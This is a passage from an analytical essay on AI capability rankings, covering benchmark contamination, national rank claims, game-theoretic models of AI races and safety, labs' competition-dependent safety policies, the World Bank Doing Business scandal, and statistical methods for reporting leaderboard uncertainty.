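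In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati company G42 presented K2 Think, a model with 32 billion parameters that they said reasoned as well as models 20 times its size. Within days, researchers from the ETH Zurich group that runs MathArena disputed the comparison. They found that at least 87 of the 173 problems in one of the mathematics tests used to evaluate K2 Think also appeared in its training data. That test supplied two thirds of the questions in the developers' average, which pooled four mathematics tests. K2 Think had also made three attempts at each problem, with a second model helping to choose the best, while its rivals got one.

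The developers had disclosed the three attempts and presented K2 Think as a complete system, not just a model. They had also released its training data, which let outsiders find the overlap. Most developers are less open, but this openness doesn't fix the problems with the score. K2 Think was also a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen, so it would have failed the originality rule that removed Naver.

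### Two countries in third place

India and South Korea's ministry both claim third place in AI for their countries. At Davos in January 2026, when a panel put India in the second tier of AI powers, the Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, objected that Stanford ranked it third. He was relying on Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a composite index of countries. The same institute's count of notable models puts South Korea third, which supports the ministry's claim.

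The tool combines 42 indicators, such as research papers, private investment and new AI laws. It scales each from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. In the edition released in late 2025, the United States scored 78.6, China 37.0, India 21.6 and South Korea 17.2. The next eight countries, from Britain down to France, were within two points of South Korea.

India leads South Korea by 4.35 points. South Korea would overtake India if Stanford moved about 8% of the total weight to an indicator on which South Korea scores 50 points higher, reducing all the other weights in proportion. If South Korea scored 100 points higher on that indicator, moving about 4% would be enough. Such indicators are plausible, since South Korea leads the world in AI patents per person, while India's strength is its large numbers of developers and papers. Even smaller changes would alter the order of the countries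 just below them.

Dividing by population also changes the ranking by number of models. The 50 American, 30 Chinese and 5 South Korean models come to roughly 0.15, 0.02 and 0.10 per million people, which puts South Korea ahead of China. Totals are more useful for judging what a country could do to others, while per-person figures are more useful for judging how well its research system works. The tool lets users set the weights, but ministers quote the default ranking.

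### Is a rank a good target?

A rank gives officials a goal that outsiders can check, which is rare in technology policy. In the Korean contest, LG's model scored highly in two rounds of evaluation by experts, users and a state agency. Only the foreign index showed that a much smaller company had built a model that scored 50% higher. A ministry that relied on its own judges could have kept believing that LG was ahead.

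A rank also helps to win money. Before its latest funding request, the ministry could report that Epoch AI had put all four second-round models on its list of notable models. 김 (2026), in the business newspaper Edaily, took this as a sign that Korea could be third in the world and as a reason to move on to frontier AI. Companies have gained skills and staff in the process, and some of these gains will last regardless of the ranking.

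Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University warned that if an outside index has too much weight, the national budget ends up optimised for a foreign leaderboard. He would use the index as a pass mark or give it 20–30% of the total, according to 서's (2026) iNews24 survey of experts. The second round's 25% was within that range. Lee also wanted the usability marks to come from repeatable measurements, such as response time, running cost and results in real workplaces, rather than impressions. This second proposal is more relevant to Motif's case, because impressions decided far more marks than the index did.

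The money might also do more for users if it went into what foreign companies neglect, such as Korean-language ability, though that is harder than it sounds. 서 (2026) reports that researchers at Seoul National University gave 9,396 Korean questions to Korean and foreign models, and the foreign models led in all seven areas, by 3.7 percentage points in basic science and 23.6 in common-sense reasoning. The Korean models tested were older ones that weren't in the contest, so the study provides little evidence about the contest's results. But it suggests that Korean models can't rely on their origin to win Korean users.

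Artificial Analysis has since moved on to newer versions of its index, so the third round cannot simply repeat the second. In October officials were still negotiating the criteria with the three teams. In 2009, Japan's budget panel asked what was wrong with being second. Ryu says he is asking experts a similar question, how close to the top a Korean model must come for the public to agree that five trillion won was well spent.

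## Whether rankings make an AI race more dangerous

A ministry that pays for a model to reach a certain rank usually wants the model soon. Many AI safety researchers worry that developers who hurry to catch a rival will spend less time making their systems safe. Game theorists have been modelling such races since 2013 and have reached different conclusions about whether a published ranking adds to the danger.

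### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone.

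A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, the leader wins and the follower can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, the follower has to make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect. Overtaking pays if

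s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the follower no reason to overtake it, which is s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it chose 0.5 instead, the follower could win by lowering its own safety level to just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth nearly 0.3 to the follower, compared with 0.25 for staying behind.

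Now suppose the leader judges the gap from a public ranking, and the ranking is wrong. The true gap is still 0.2, and the follower knows it:

| Gap shown by the ranking | Leader's safety | Follower's best reply | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | Stay behind | 80% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 0.4 | Stay behind | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | Overtake, with safety just under 0.3 | Just over 70% |
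| 0.3 | 0.6 | Overtake, with safety just under 0.4 | Just over 60% |

A ranking raises the danger if it makes the race look closer than it is, even though nobody's capability has changed. A ranking that exaggerates the lead makes the leader careful, but an informed follower can take advantage of that caution. If the follower also believed the exaggerated gap of 0.3, it would stay behind, and the chance of disaster would fall to 40%.

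Enmity matters as much as the gap in the formula. Two companies that would lose only some sales to each other might have an e of 0.25, and with a gap of 0.2 the leader could keep a safety level of 0.8. If their governments came to see the loss as a national defeat and e rose to 0.5, the leader's safety would fall to 0.4. Reading a company leaderboard as a contest between countries could therefore matter as much as an error in the scores. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how to convert an Arena score or a lag in months into Δ, or how to measure e.

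### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In one, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In another, each team knows only its own, and in the last, every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| µ | e | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
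| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team can gain at most one point of score by dropping all its precautions, so µ measures how much capability counts compared with recklessness. At µ = 3, the teams' capabilities can differ by up to three points.

The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, which is why the paper treats information about capability as a hazard. When teams know only their own capability, the strong ones are careful because they will probably win anyway. A reckless team then wins only if every team is weak, which is unlikely when µ is large. When everyone's capability is public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the second team is close behind, and two strong teams can easily be close. With e = 0.5, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once µ passes about 1.7.

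More competitors also bring the top two closer together. With five teams instead of two, the 16% in the table rises to 33%. By this argument, a leaderboard with a crowded top ten is more worrying than one with a clear leader and a distant second.

### When openness lowers the risk

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state A beats state B is

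P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k_A − k_B)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that Arena uses for votes. The number m, called decisiveness, sets how reliably a small lead wins. With a lead of 0.2, A wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the leader's safety returns to Δ/e.

Publishing capabilities now leads rivals to compete less if they learn they are far apart, and to take less care over safety if they learn they are close. With µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public knowledge was more dangerous when m was above 6 and safer when m was below 6. When winning depends partly on luck, skimping on safety does little to improve a team's chances, and a leader with a close rival gains less from it.

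*Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states decide when to deploy a risky technology. It finds that between highly adversarial rivals, the shared risk can fall if the laggard catches up. A desperate laggard may deploy a technology before it is safe because it has no other way to compete.

Openness can also help rivals slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can each choose any speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. If the danger is low, they race. At intermediate danger, racing and slowing down together are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to sustain, because a firm could break the agreement for some time before anyone noticed.

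How a rival responds to news of a lead also depends on whether it can still catch up. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) assumes that it can, and models a laboratory deciding whether to speed up its research after another laboratory has published a warning about a dangerous capability. The warning makes speeding up look riskier, but it also suggests that the other laboratory is advanced. Suppose that speeding up has a net payoff of 3 if the other laboratory is advanced and −1 if it isn't. A laboratory will then speed up if it thinks the chance that its rival is advanced is above 25%. If a confirmed danger lowers both payoffs by 1, the chance has to be above 50%. A high benchmark score signals progress without signalling danger, so it should provoke a rival more easily than a safety warning does. If the lead were insurmountable, the same news would discourage the rival.

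Decisiveness is probably the most important of these assumptions, followed by enmity and by what the rivals would believe if there were no ranking. A developer's lead on a leaderboard has so far lasted months at most, and a small lead is weak evidence of who will build a decisive system, if anyone does. This suggests that m is low, in which case openness helps. But developers act on what they believe m to be, and a company that expects AI to start improving itself very soon may think that a lead of weeks will be decisive.

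Speed can also reduce safety even if developers keep all their precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Developers would then know less about making the next system safe.

### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a classic example of a race in which one side misjudged the other. After the launch of Sputnik, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In 1961, American officials learned, partly from satellite photographs,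 that the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Khrushchev wanted the Americans to conclude that they were hopelessly behind and give way. But they could not check his boast, and a country that thinks it may be losing a race, but can't tell how far behind it is, has reason to hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its real numbers. It had little reason to, since those numbers would have exposed its weakness.

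The missile gap explains the haste of the American build-up better than its size. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, four years after it learned that the gap did not exist. The atomic bomb project was similar. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several of its scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. Yet the work continued after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A programme that already has money and staff may continue even after the estimate that started it is corrected.

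Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast the missile race with South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, which stayed secret and did not set off a race, and with the space race, which the Soviet Union started by showing what it could do. These cases differ in many ways besides secrecy, so they illustrate the model but don't test it.

The missile gap is an argument for good public measurement of AI, because it grew out of secret estimates and boasts in the absence of a reliable count. It is a weaker argument for current leaderboards, since they can be misleading too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* gives DeepSeek-R1 as an example of a Chinese success that Western observers overrated, since a simple extrapolation from earlier models could have predicted its performance. Epoch AI's preliminary score for Kimi K3 was also on trend. Leaderboards can also lead observers to underrate progress,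 because they leave out models that companies keep private.

### How people play when they are behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simplified AI race. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

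Both hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option right after their opponent had done so, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest analysis.

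The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, being further ahead did not make them safer.

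The experiment varied only the maximum risk, so it can't show whether players would have been safer without knowing how their rivals were doing. It gives stronger evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, which suggests that news of what a rival has done about safety may matter more than news of its rank.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' safety rules take competitors into account. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless the company has measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. But version 2.2 already included a footnote that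 Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause. Semafor quotes an executive who had told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dated July 2026, an appendix sets out what the company will do in different competitive situations:

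- If Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and will delay until it can.

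"Highly capable" here refers to a threshold for AI that automates AI research, so neither promise covers an ordinary release.

Anthropic's promise about a lead works much like the formula s = Δ/e, because it commits the company to more safety when its lead is large. A ranking could matter here because Anthropic has to judge whether its lead is significant, and it admits that it will often lack the information to be sure. The policy doesn't name any leaderboard as evidence, but a ranking that wrongly showed a rival close behind could help to end a delay that the true gap would have required.

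The policy also contains some protection against this. Anthropic says the appendix does not prevent it from pausing in other cases, and that it would strongly consider doing so. If the company judges that AI systems such as its own pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that competitors pose similar risks, it must publish an analysis comparing its models and safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report. The second promise in the list would make competition a reason for more caution, but only if every serious competitor was careful.

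In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, that allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

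OpenAI's clause depends on a rival's release and its safeguards, so a rival's high score alone would not trigger it. Outsiders can partly check those conditions, whereas Anthropic's promise depends on the company's own belief about its lead.

At least one lab has slowed down despite competition. In August 2026, a month after Kimi K3's release, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported that new safeguards were setting the pace of its work. Its upcoming Astra model had shown signs of reaching OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of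 its strongest models to improve safety and security, which somewhat weakened its position against rivals. OpenAI now wants all developers to accept shared thresholds because, it argues, a lab that holds back alone can lose ground.

### Releases that companies brought forward

Companies have sped up after a rival's success, though it is hard to show that a ranking was the reason. A week after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which it had already promised for around the end of the month.

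A leaderboard was more directly involved that December, when Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken first place on Arena's text list in November. The Verge reported that OpenAI then moved up the release of GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later in December. OpenAI released the model on 11 December, but Fidji Simo, its head of applications, told reporters that the code red was not the reason for the timing. OpenAI also had reasons besides the ranking to worry about Gemini 3, which had strong reviews and could reach a huge audience through Google's products. Neither episode shows that OpenAI shortened its safety tests.

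Ding examined whether Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 changed OpenAI's release schedule, and concluded that public records are not enough to tell. There is better evidence from mathematics, where OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Since a rumour was enough to redirect the company's research, abolishing leaderboards would not remove this kind of pressure.

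### The case for publishing rankings

Defenders of rankings can reply that the race exists whether or not anyone publishes the results. Companies test each other's released models anyway, and governments have intelligence agencies. Without public results, voters and smaller countries would know less, while the main rivals would still know a good deal and guess the rest, as the Americans did in 1957.

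Rankings can also keep a leader from becoming complacent. OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users their first reasoning model, o3-mini, within two weeks of R1's release. Some economic research supports this. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which innovation first rises with competition and then falls. Firms that are level with each other innovate to get ahead, while a firm that is far behind may see little point in trying.

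Close competition makes firms work harder, which is a good argument for ranking price, speed or ordinary usefulness, where the worst result of haste is a poor product. The argument is less reassuring for dangerous capabilities, where a release that benefits customers can also endanger everyone else. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, close competition leaves the leader the least room for safety.

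### Whether rank is what matters

Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the technology business in the United States and China, argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that America is running the wrong race. He says AI has no finish line and notes that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. First place on a benchmark changes hands almost monthly and gives no lasting advantage. On this view, the countries that use AI most widely will benefit most, and China has concentrated on putting "good enough" models to work. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has passed 100 million daily users, and developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times.

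Graylin's most striking example is military use. An American armed service can take more than a year to certify a model for classified work, and Graylin cites reports that officers planned recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A two-month lead at the frontier makes little difference to an organisation that far behind it.

If Graylin is right, the race models set e (enmity) too high, because a country that loses first place but can catch up within months has lost little. With a gap of 0.2, enmity of 0.2 would let the leader choose complete safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a related argument using the size of the winner's advantage, a quantity similar to enmity, and concludes that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium on superintelligence.

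But Graylin relies on rankings too, including a list of the most-used models on OpenRouter, where four of the top six were Chinese in April 2026. A country can compete for prestige through downloads as easily as through test scores. The argument about adoption also works best for ordinary commercial AI. A model that finds serious flaws in widely used software can matter within days of being finished, even if few people use it. Graylin answers that such advantages don't last long, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon equalled Mythos Preview at hacking and was available to everyone. But Mythos Preview scored well ahead of GPT-5.5 when CAISI ran both on ExploitBench.

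### How talk of a race can help to create one

In a 2018 paper on the rhetoric of an AI race, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh separated the risks of a real race from the risks of calling AI development a race when it may not be one. They argued that the talk alone can make governments feel insecure, discourage cooperation on safety and provoke the other side into racing. They suggested describing AI as a shared project instead. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the claim that China was sprinting to superintelligence came almost entirely from American sources.

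The race models help show how words could have this effect. Telling a government that losing would be a catastrophe raises e, and telling it that the next breakthrough will decide everything raises m. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that hype about rapid and certain progress could increase the risk unnecessarily, when surveyed experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Many leading developers now expect it within a few years, so the belief in a decisive race is harder to dismiss as hype.

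Rankings give people who describe AI development as a race a specific number and date to cite. If the race narrative had been weaker, the Arena rankings might have remained a guide for people choosing a chatbot.

The rhetoric can't be the whole explanation. American and Chinese companies compete for customers, and American chip restrictions are real whatever anyone calls the contest. Laboratories within one country also push each other to move faster without any national narrative, as OpenAI and Google did in late 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing tends to make developers secretive. A race that began partly from public scores could therefore lead developers to publish fewer of them, leaving each side unsure how strong the other's best models are.

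## How to design capability metrics that resist misuse

If developers keep publishing scores, the organisations that run the benchmarks can make those scores harder to inflate and misread, because they decide what to test, what developers may enter, who runs each test, and how to combine and report the results.

### What to test

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is a group of government testing bodies. Its *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that nine countries and the European Union completed in July, recommends keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private so that developers can't train models on them. It also advises testers to avoid saturated tests and to check beforehand whether a test has enough questions to show the differences they care about. It warns that testers who want a computer to do the marking tend to drift towards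 testing abilities that a computer can mark. This may be one reason why mathematics and programming fill so many leaderboards.

Even private questions need replacing, because a company can see them whenever a tester sends them to its servers. MathArena takes new ones from each season's competitions. But when the questions change, old and new scores are no longer comparable, as happened when Artificial Analysis changed its index in October. Running both sets of questions for a few months would show how much of a change in the gap comes from the new questions.

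Testing several domains prevents people from reading a narrow win as a general lead. In July, Kimi K3 ranked first at web design but trailed far behind at hacking. CAISI's suite, for example, covers five domains and weights them equally. Broad testing is expensive, however, and testers who try to save money end up with few questions in each domain. K3's overall cyber score rested on only 41 tasks, so CAISI gave it a wider error bar than the other models' scores.

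### What developers may enter

When a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes the best score, that score partly reflects luck. The remedy is to register every version before testing it and to publish all the scores. Medicine adopted a similar rule in 2005, when leading journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients.

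If companies registered each version they test, readers could discount a score for luck. A company that tests 27 versions with 3,000 votes each can gain about 13 points by luck alone, which was the gap between first and seventh place on Arena's text list for early September 2026.

Singh and colleagues proposed this rule for Arena along with several others. One was to retire the same share of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, for example the bottom 30% of each group, because open models had been disappearing faster. Another was to return to a method Arena's organisers had once proposed, which schedules more battles for the models whose scores are least certain.

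Registration would burden developers most, because it would show competitors what they are working on. Some would probably stop testing unfinished models on the site, and Arena would lose a service that its customers value. Arena has settled for a "preliminary" tag on models that went through anonymous testing.

Even complete registration would leave some luck at the top of the list. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied SWE-bench Verified, on which 173 models had attempted 500 programming tasks. They estimated the luck in four steps:

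1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank the models on those tasks alone.
2. Take the winner of that draw and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Scale the average down, because a sample of 268 is noisier than the full 500.

Two models tied for first place at 79.2%, and the method attributed an estimated 0.9 points of that score to luck. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. To check the method, the researchers ranked models on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, correcting for luck cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

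Keeping questions private doesn't reduce this score inflation, because it comes from luck on a limited number of tasks. By the paper's rule of thumb, cutting the inflation to a third requires nine times as many tasks, so SWE-bench Verified would need about 4,500 tasks instead of 500 to reduce it from 0.9 points to 0.3.

### Who runs the test

The World Bank's Doing Business index shows what can happen when an organisation ranks countries that it needs something from. According to Verdict, leaders including David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin set national targets based on the index, and the Bank made some loans conditional on a better rank.

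After staff reported irregularities in the data, the World Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the firm's report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), the finished draft of *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th in October 2017, down from 78th in the previous edition. China's score had improved, but less than those of the countries around it. Senior Chinese officials had been complaining about the rank for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its members, including China, to raise more capital.

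Aides to the Bank's president asked what would happen if staff added Hong Kong's data to China's. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. Staff then considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have helped other countries too. A small group then looked for figures that could reasonably be questioned and changed three of them, which covered starting a business, legal rights in lending and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point.

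| What staff counted | China's rank |
|---|---|
| The data as first calculated | 85th |
| The same data with three figures changed (published) | 78th |
| The original data plus Hong Kong's | 70th |

Outside readers could hardly have noticed the changes. Staff could defend at least one of them, because experts disagreed about the effect of the Chinese law in question. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, and they found no proof that the president, Jim Yong Kim, had ordered the changes. Georgieva rejected the findings about her.

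Money was more directly involved in the 2020 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business index. The draft ranked Jordan as the most improved country, and a director told the team to find a way to move it down. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was buying advice from the Bank, some of it about improving its Doing Business results. Machen and colleagues warned that such contracts could look like a way for countries to buy a better rank. The World Bank (2021) ended the index in September 2021.

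The investigators recommended a written method, outside audits, public data and a barrier between the people who rank countries and the people who advise those countries. They also suggested keeping each new ranking inside the team until it was final, because the pressure over China began when the president's office asked how the country was "coming out".

An AI leaderboard could adopt all of these. Arena has already adopted some. For example, it has published the program that calculates its rankings, although outsiders would also need all the votes to repeat the calculation. But Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks, which is the same kind of conflict of interest that the Bank had with Saudi Arabia. Nobody has shown that Arena gave in to it. A government tester such as CAISI has no customers to please, but it answers to a minister who wants his country to win.

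### How to combine the results

Fixing the weights and method in advance stops a ranker from choosing them for the result they produce. The World Bank's staff regarded it as policy not to announce and apply a new method in the same edition, but nobody had written the rule down. In 2019 the same director brought a planned change to one indicator forward by a year after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He told the investigators that the change made the index more accurate. It may have, but he already knew its effect on Azerbaijan when he decided to bring it forward.

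AI indices change more often than the World Bank's Doing Business index did, usually for good reasons such as benchmark saturation. Requiring every change to wait for the next edition would leave an index out of date for a while, but that seems acceptable for a score that officials quote.

A leaderboard's order also depends partly on less visible choices by its operator. Arena used to rate models with the Elo system from chess, and the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that Elo lets the operator set how much one win or loss changes a rating.

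Publishing results under several sets of weights shows whether a conclusion depends on the weighting. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of anywhere from 4 to 20 points, depending on which of CAISI's tests were counted and how heavily. That range describes the gap better than any single figure. But publishing several results also lets partisan readers pick the one that suits them.

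### Redrawing Arena's list as tied groups

A rank doesn't show how close the entries are or how certain their order is. Scores with margins of error show both. Phoenix printed Arena's general text list for 31 August to 6 September 2026 this way, giving the top ten and the three highest Chinese models below it. Claude Fable 5 was first with 1,507 ± 5, and an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, was second with 1,505 ± 4. Kimi K3 was twelfth with 1,489 ± 5.

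One simple rule treats two models as tied if the gap between them is smaller than their combined margin, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For the top two models the combined margin is √(5² + 4²), or 6.4 points, and the gap is 2, so they tie. The highest model forms a group with every model tied with it, then the highest model left over starts the next group. Applied to the 13 models, the rule gives four groups:

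| Group | Models, with Arena's rank | Scores | Votes Fable 5 would win against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claude Fable 5 (1), Claude Opus 4.6 high (2), Claude Fable 5.1 max (3), Claude Opus 4.7 high (4), Muse Spark 1.2 (5) | 1,499–1,507 | 51.2% or fewer |
| B | Claude Opus 4.6 (6), Claude Opus 4.7 (7), Gemini 3.8 Flash high (8), Claude Opus 5 high (9) | 1,493–1,498 | 51.3–52.0% |
| C | Muse Spark 1.1 (10), Kimi K3 max (12) | 1,489–1,492 | 52.2–52.6% |
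| D | GLM-5.3 max (20), Qwen3.8 max (22) | 1,480–1,482 | 53.6–53.9% |

Fable 5, in first place, leads Kimi K3, in twelfth, by 18 points, which means it would win only about 526 of every 1,000 votes between them. The lead is small, but it is well beyond the combined margin of 7 points, so the votes do show that Fable 5 is ahead.

Grouping also has problems. Muse Spark 1.1 missed group B by less than a fifth of a point. Fable 5.1 had only 2,906 votes and a margin of ± 11, and a model with a margin that wide can tie with the leader partly because its score is imprecise.

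The choice of grouping rule matters even more. Xu and colleagues calculate the range of ranks each model could hold, and add models to a group as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. Based on the margins on Arena's list, Fable 5 could be anywhere from first to sixth, and Kimi K3 could be as high as fifth. Their ranges overlap at fifth and sixth, so this rule puts Kimi K3 in the leading group with Fable 5. The same votes could therefore produce the headline "Chinese model joins the top group" under this rule and "Chinese model in third tier" under the other. Leaderboard operators should publish their rule before the results come in.

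On SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues put 13 of the 173 models in the leading group. The top two models each came first in about 30% of the random draws, and the third-place model came first in 26%.

The range of ranks is difficult to calculate correctly when models are truly equal, which is when readers need it most. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that ranges from an ordinary resampling method contained the true ranks only 66% of the time when some models were tied. A method that tests every pair of models and corrects for the number of tests reached 98%. Xu and colleagues make resampling work with ties by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains.

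A gap between two models' scores can also be statistically certain but too small to matter. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, suggest choosing in advance a margin below which two models count as equivalent, such as 2 percentage points on the MMLU exam. They also found that the certainty of a ranking depends on what one wants to conclude from it. Their data contained 15 models' answers on 57 subjects, with each question asked in 100 wordings. When they treated every answer as independent evidence, the models were clearly separated. When they asked how the models would rank on subjects outside the test, several of the models' uncertainty ranges overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

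If Arena's users decided that winning 55 votes in 100 was the smallest lead worth mentioning, the margin would be 35 points and all 13 models in the table would count as equivalent.

Real leads would still show under this treatment. On Arena's front-end coding list that week, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was first with 1,797 ± 24 and Kimi K3 was fifth with 1,674 ± 11. At that gap, voters would choose Astra's work over K3's about two times out of three. K3 had been first on that list seven weeks earlier.

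### Reporting a lag or a national total

An estimated lag in months also needs a range, which should reflect the choice of method as well as the noise in the scores. In July, Kimi K3 was weeks behind by one index and months behind by another, so either figure alone would have misled people. Counts of successes need ranges too. K3 completed the simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

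A national total needs a written rule, because the September list supports very different totals. American companies held all ten top places, but the best Chinese model would win 47.4% of votes against the best American one. Taken alone, the first fact would suggest that China was far behind, and the second that the contest was nearly even.

The rule should specify which models count, how to assign them a nationality, and whether to exclude unreleased models. It should also define what counts as one model. Anthropic held seven of the ten places with five models because Arena lists some models twice at different settings.

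### Whether better metrics displace worse ones

Supercomputing has had alternatives to HPL for years. TOP500 publishes the HPCG and Green500 lists on the same website as its HPL ranking, and the HPCG lists there go back to November 2017. If better metrics displaced worse ones, HPL should have lost some influence by now.

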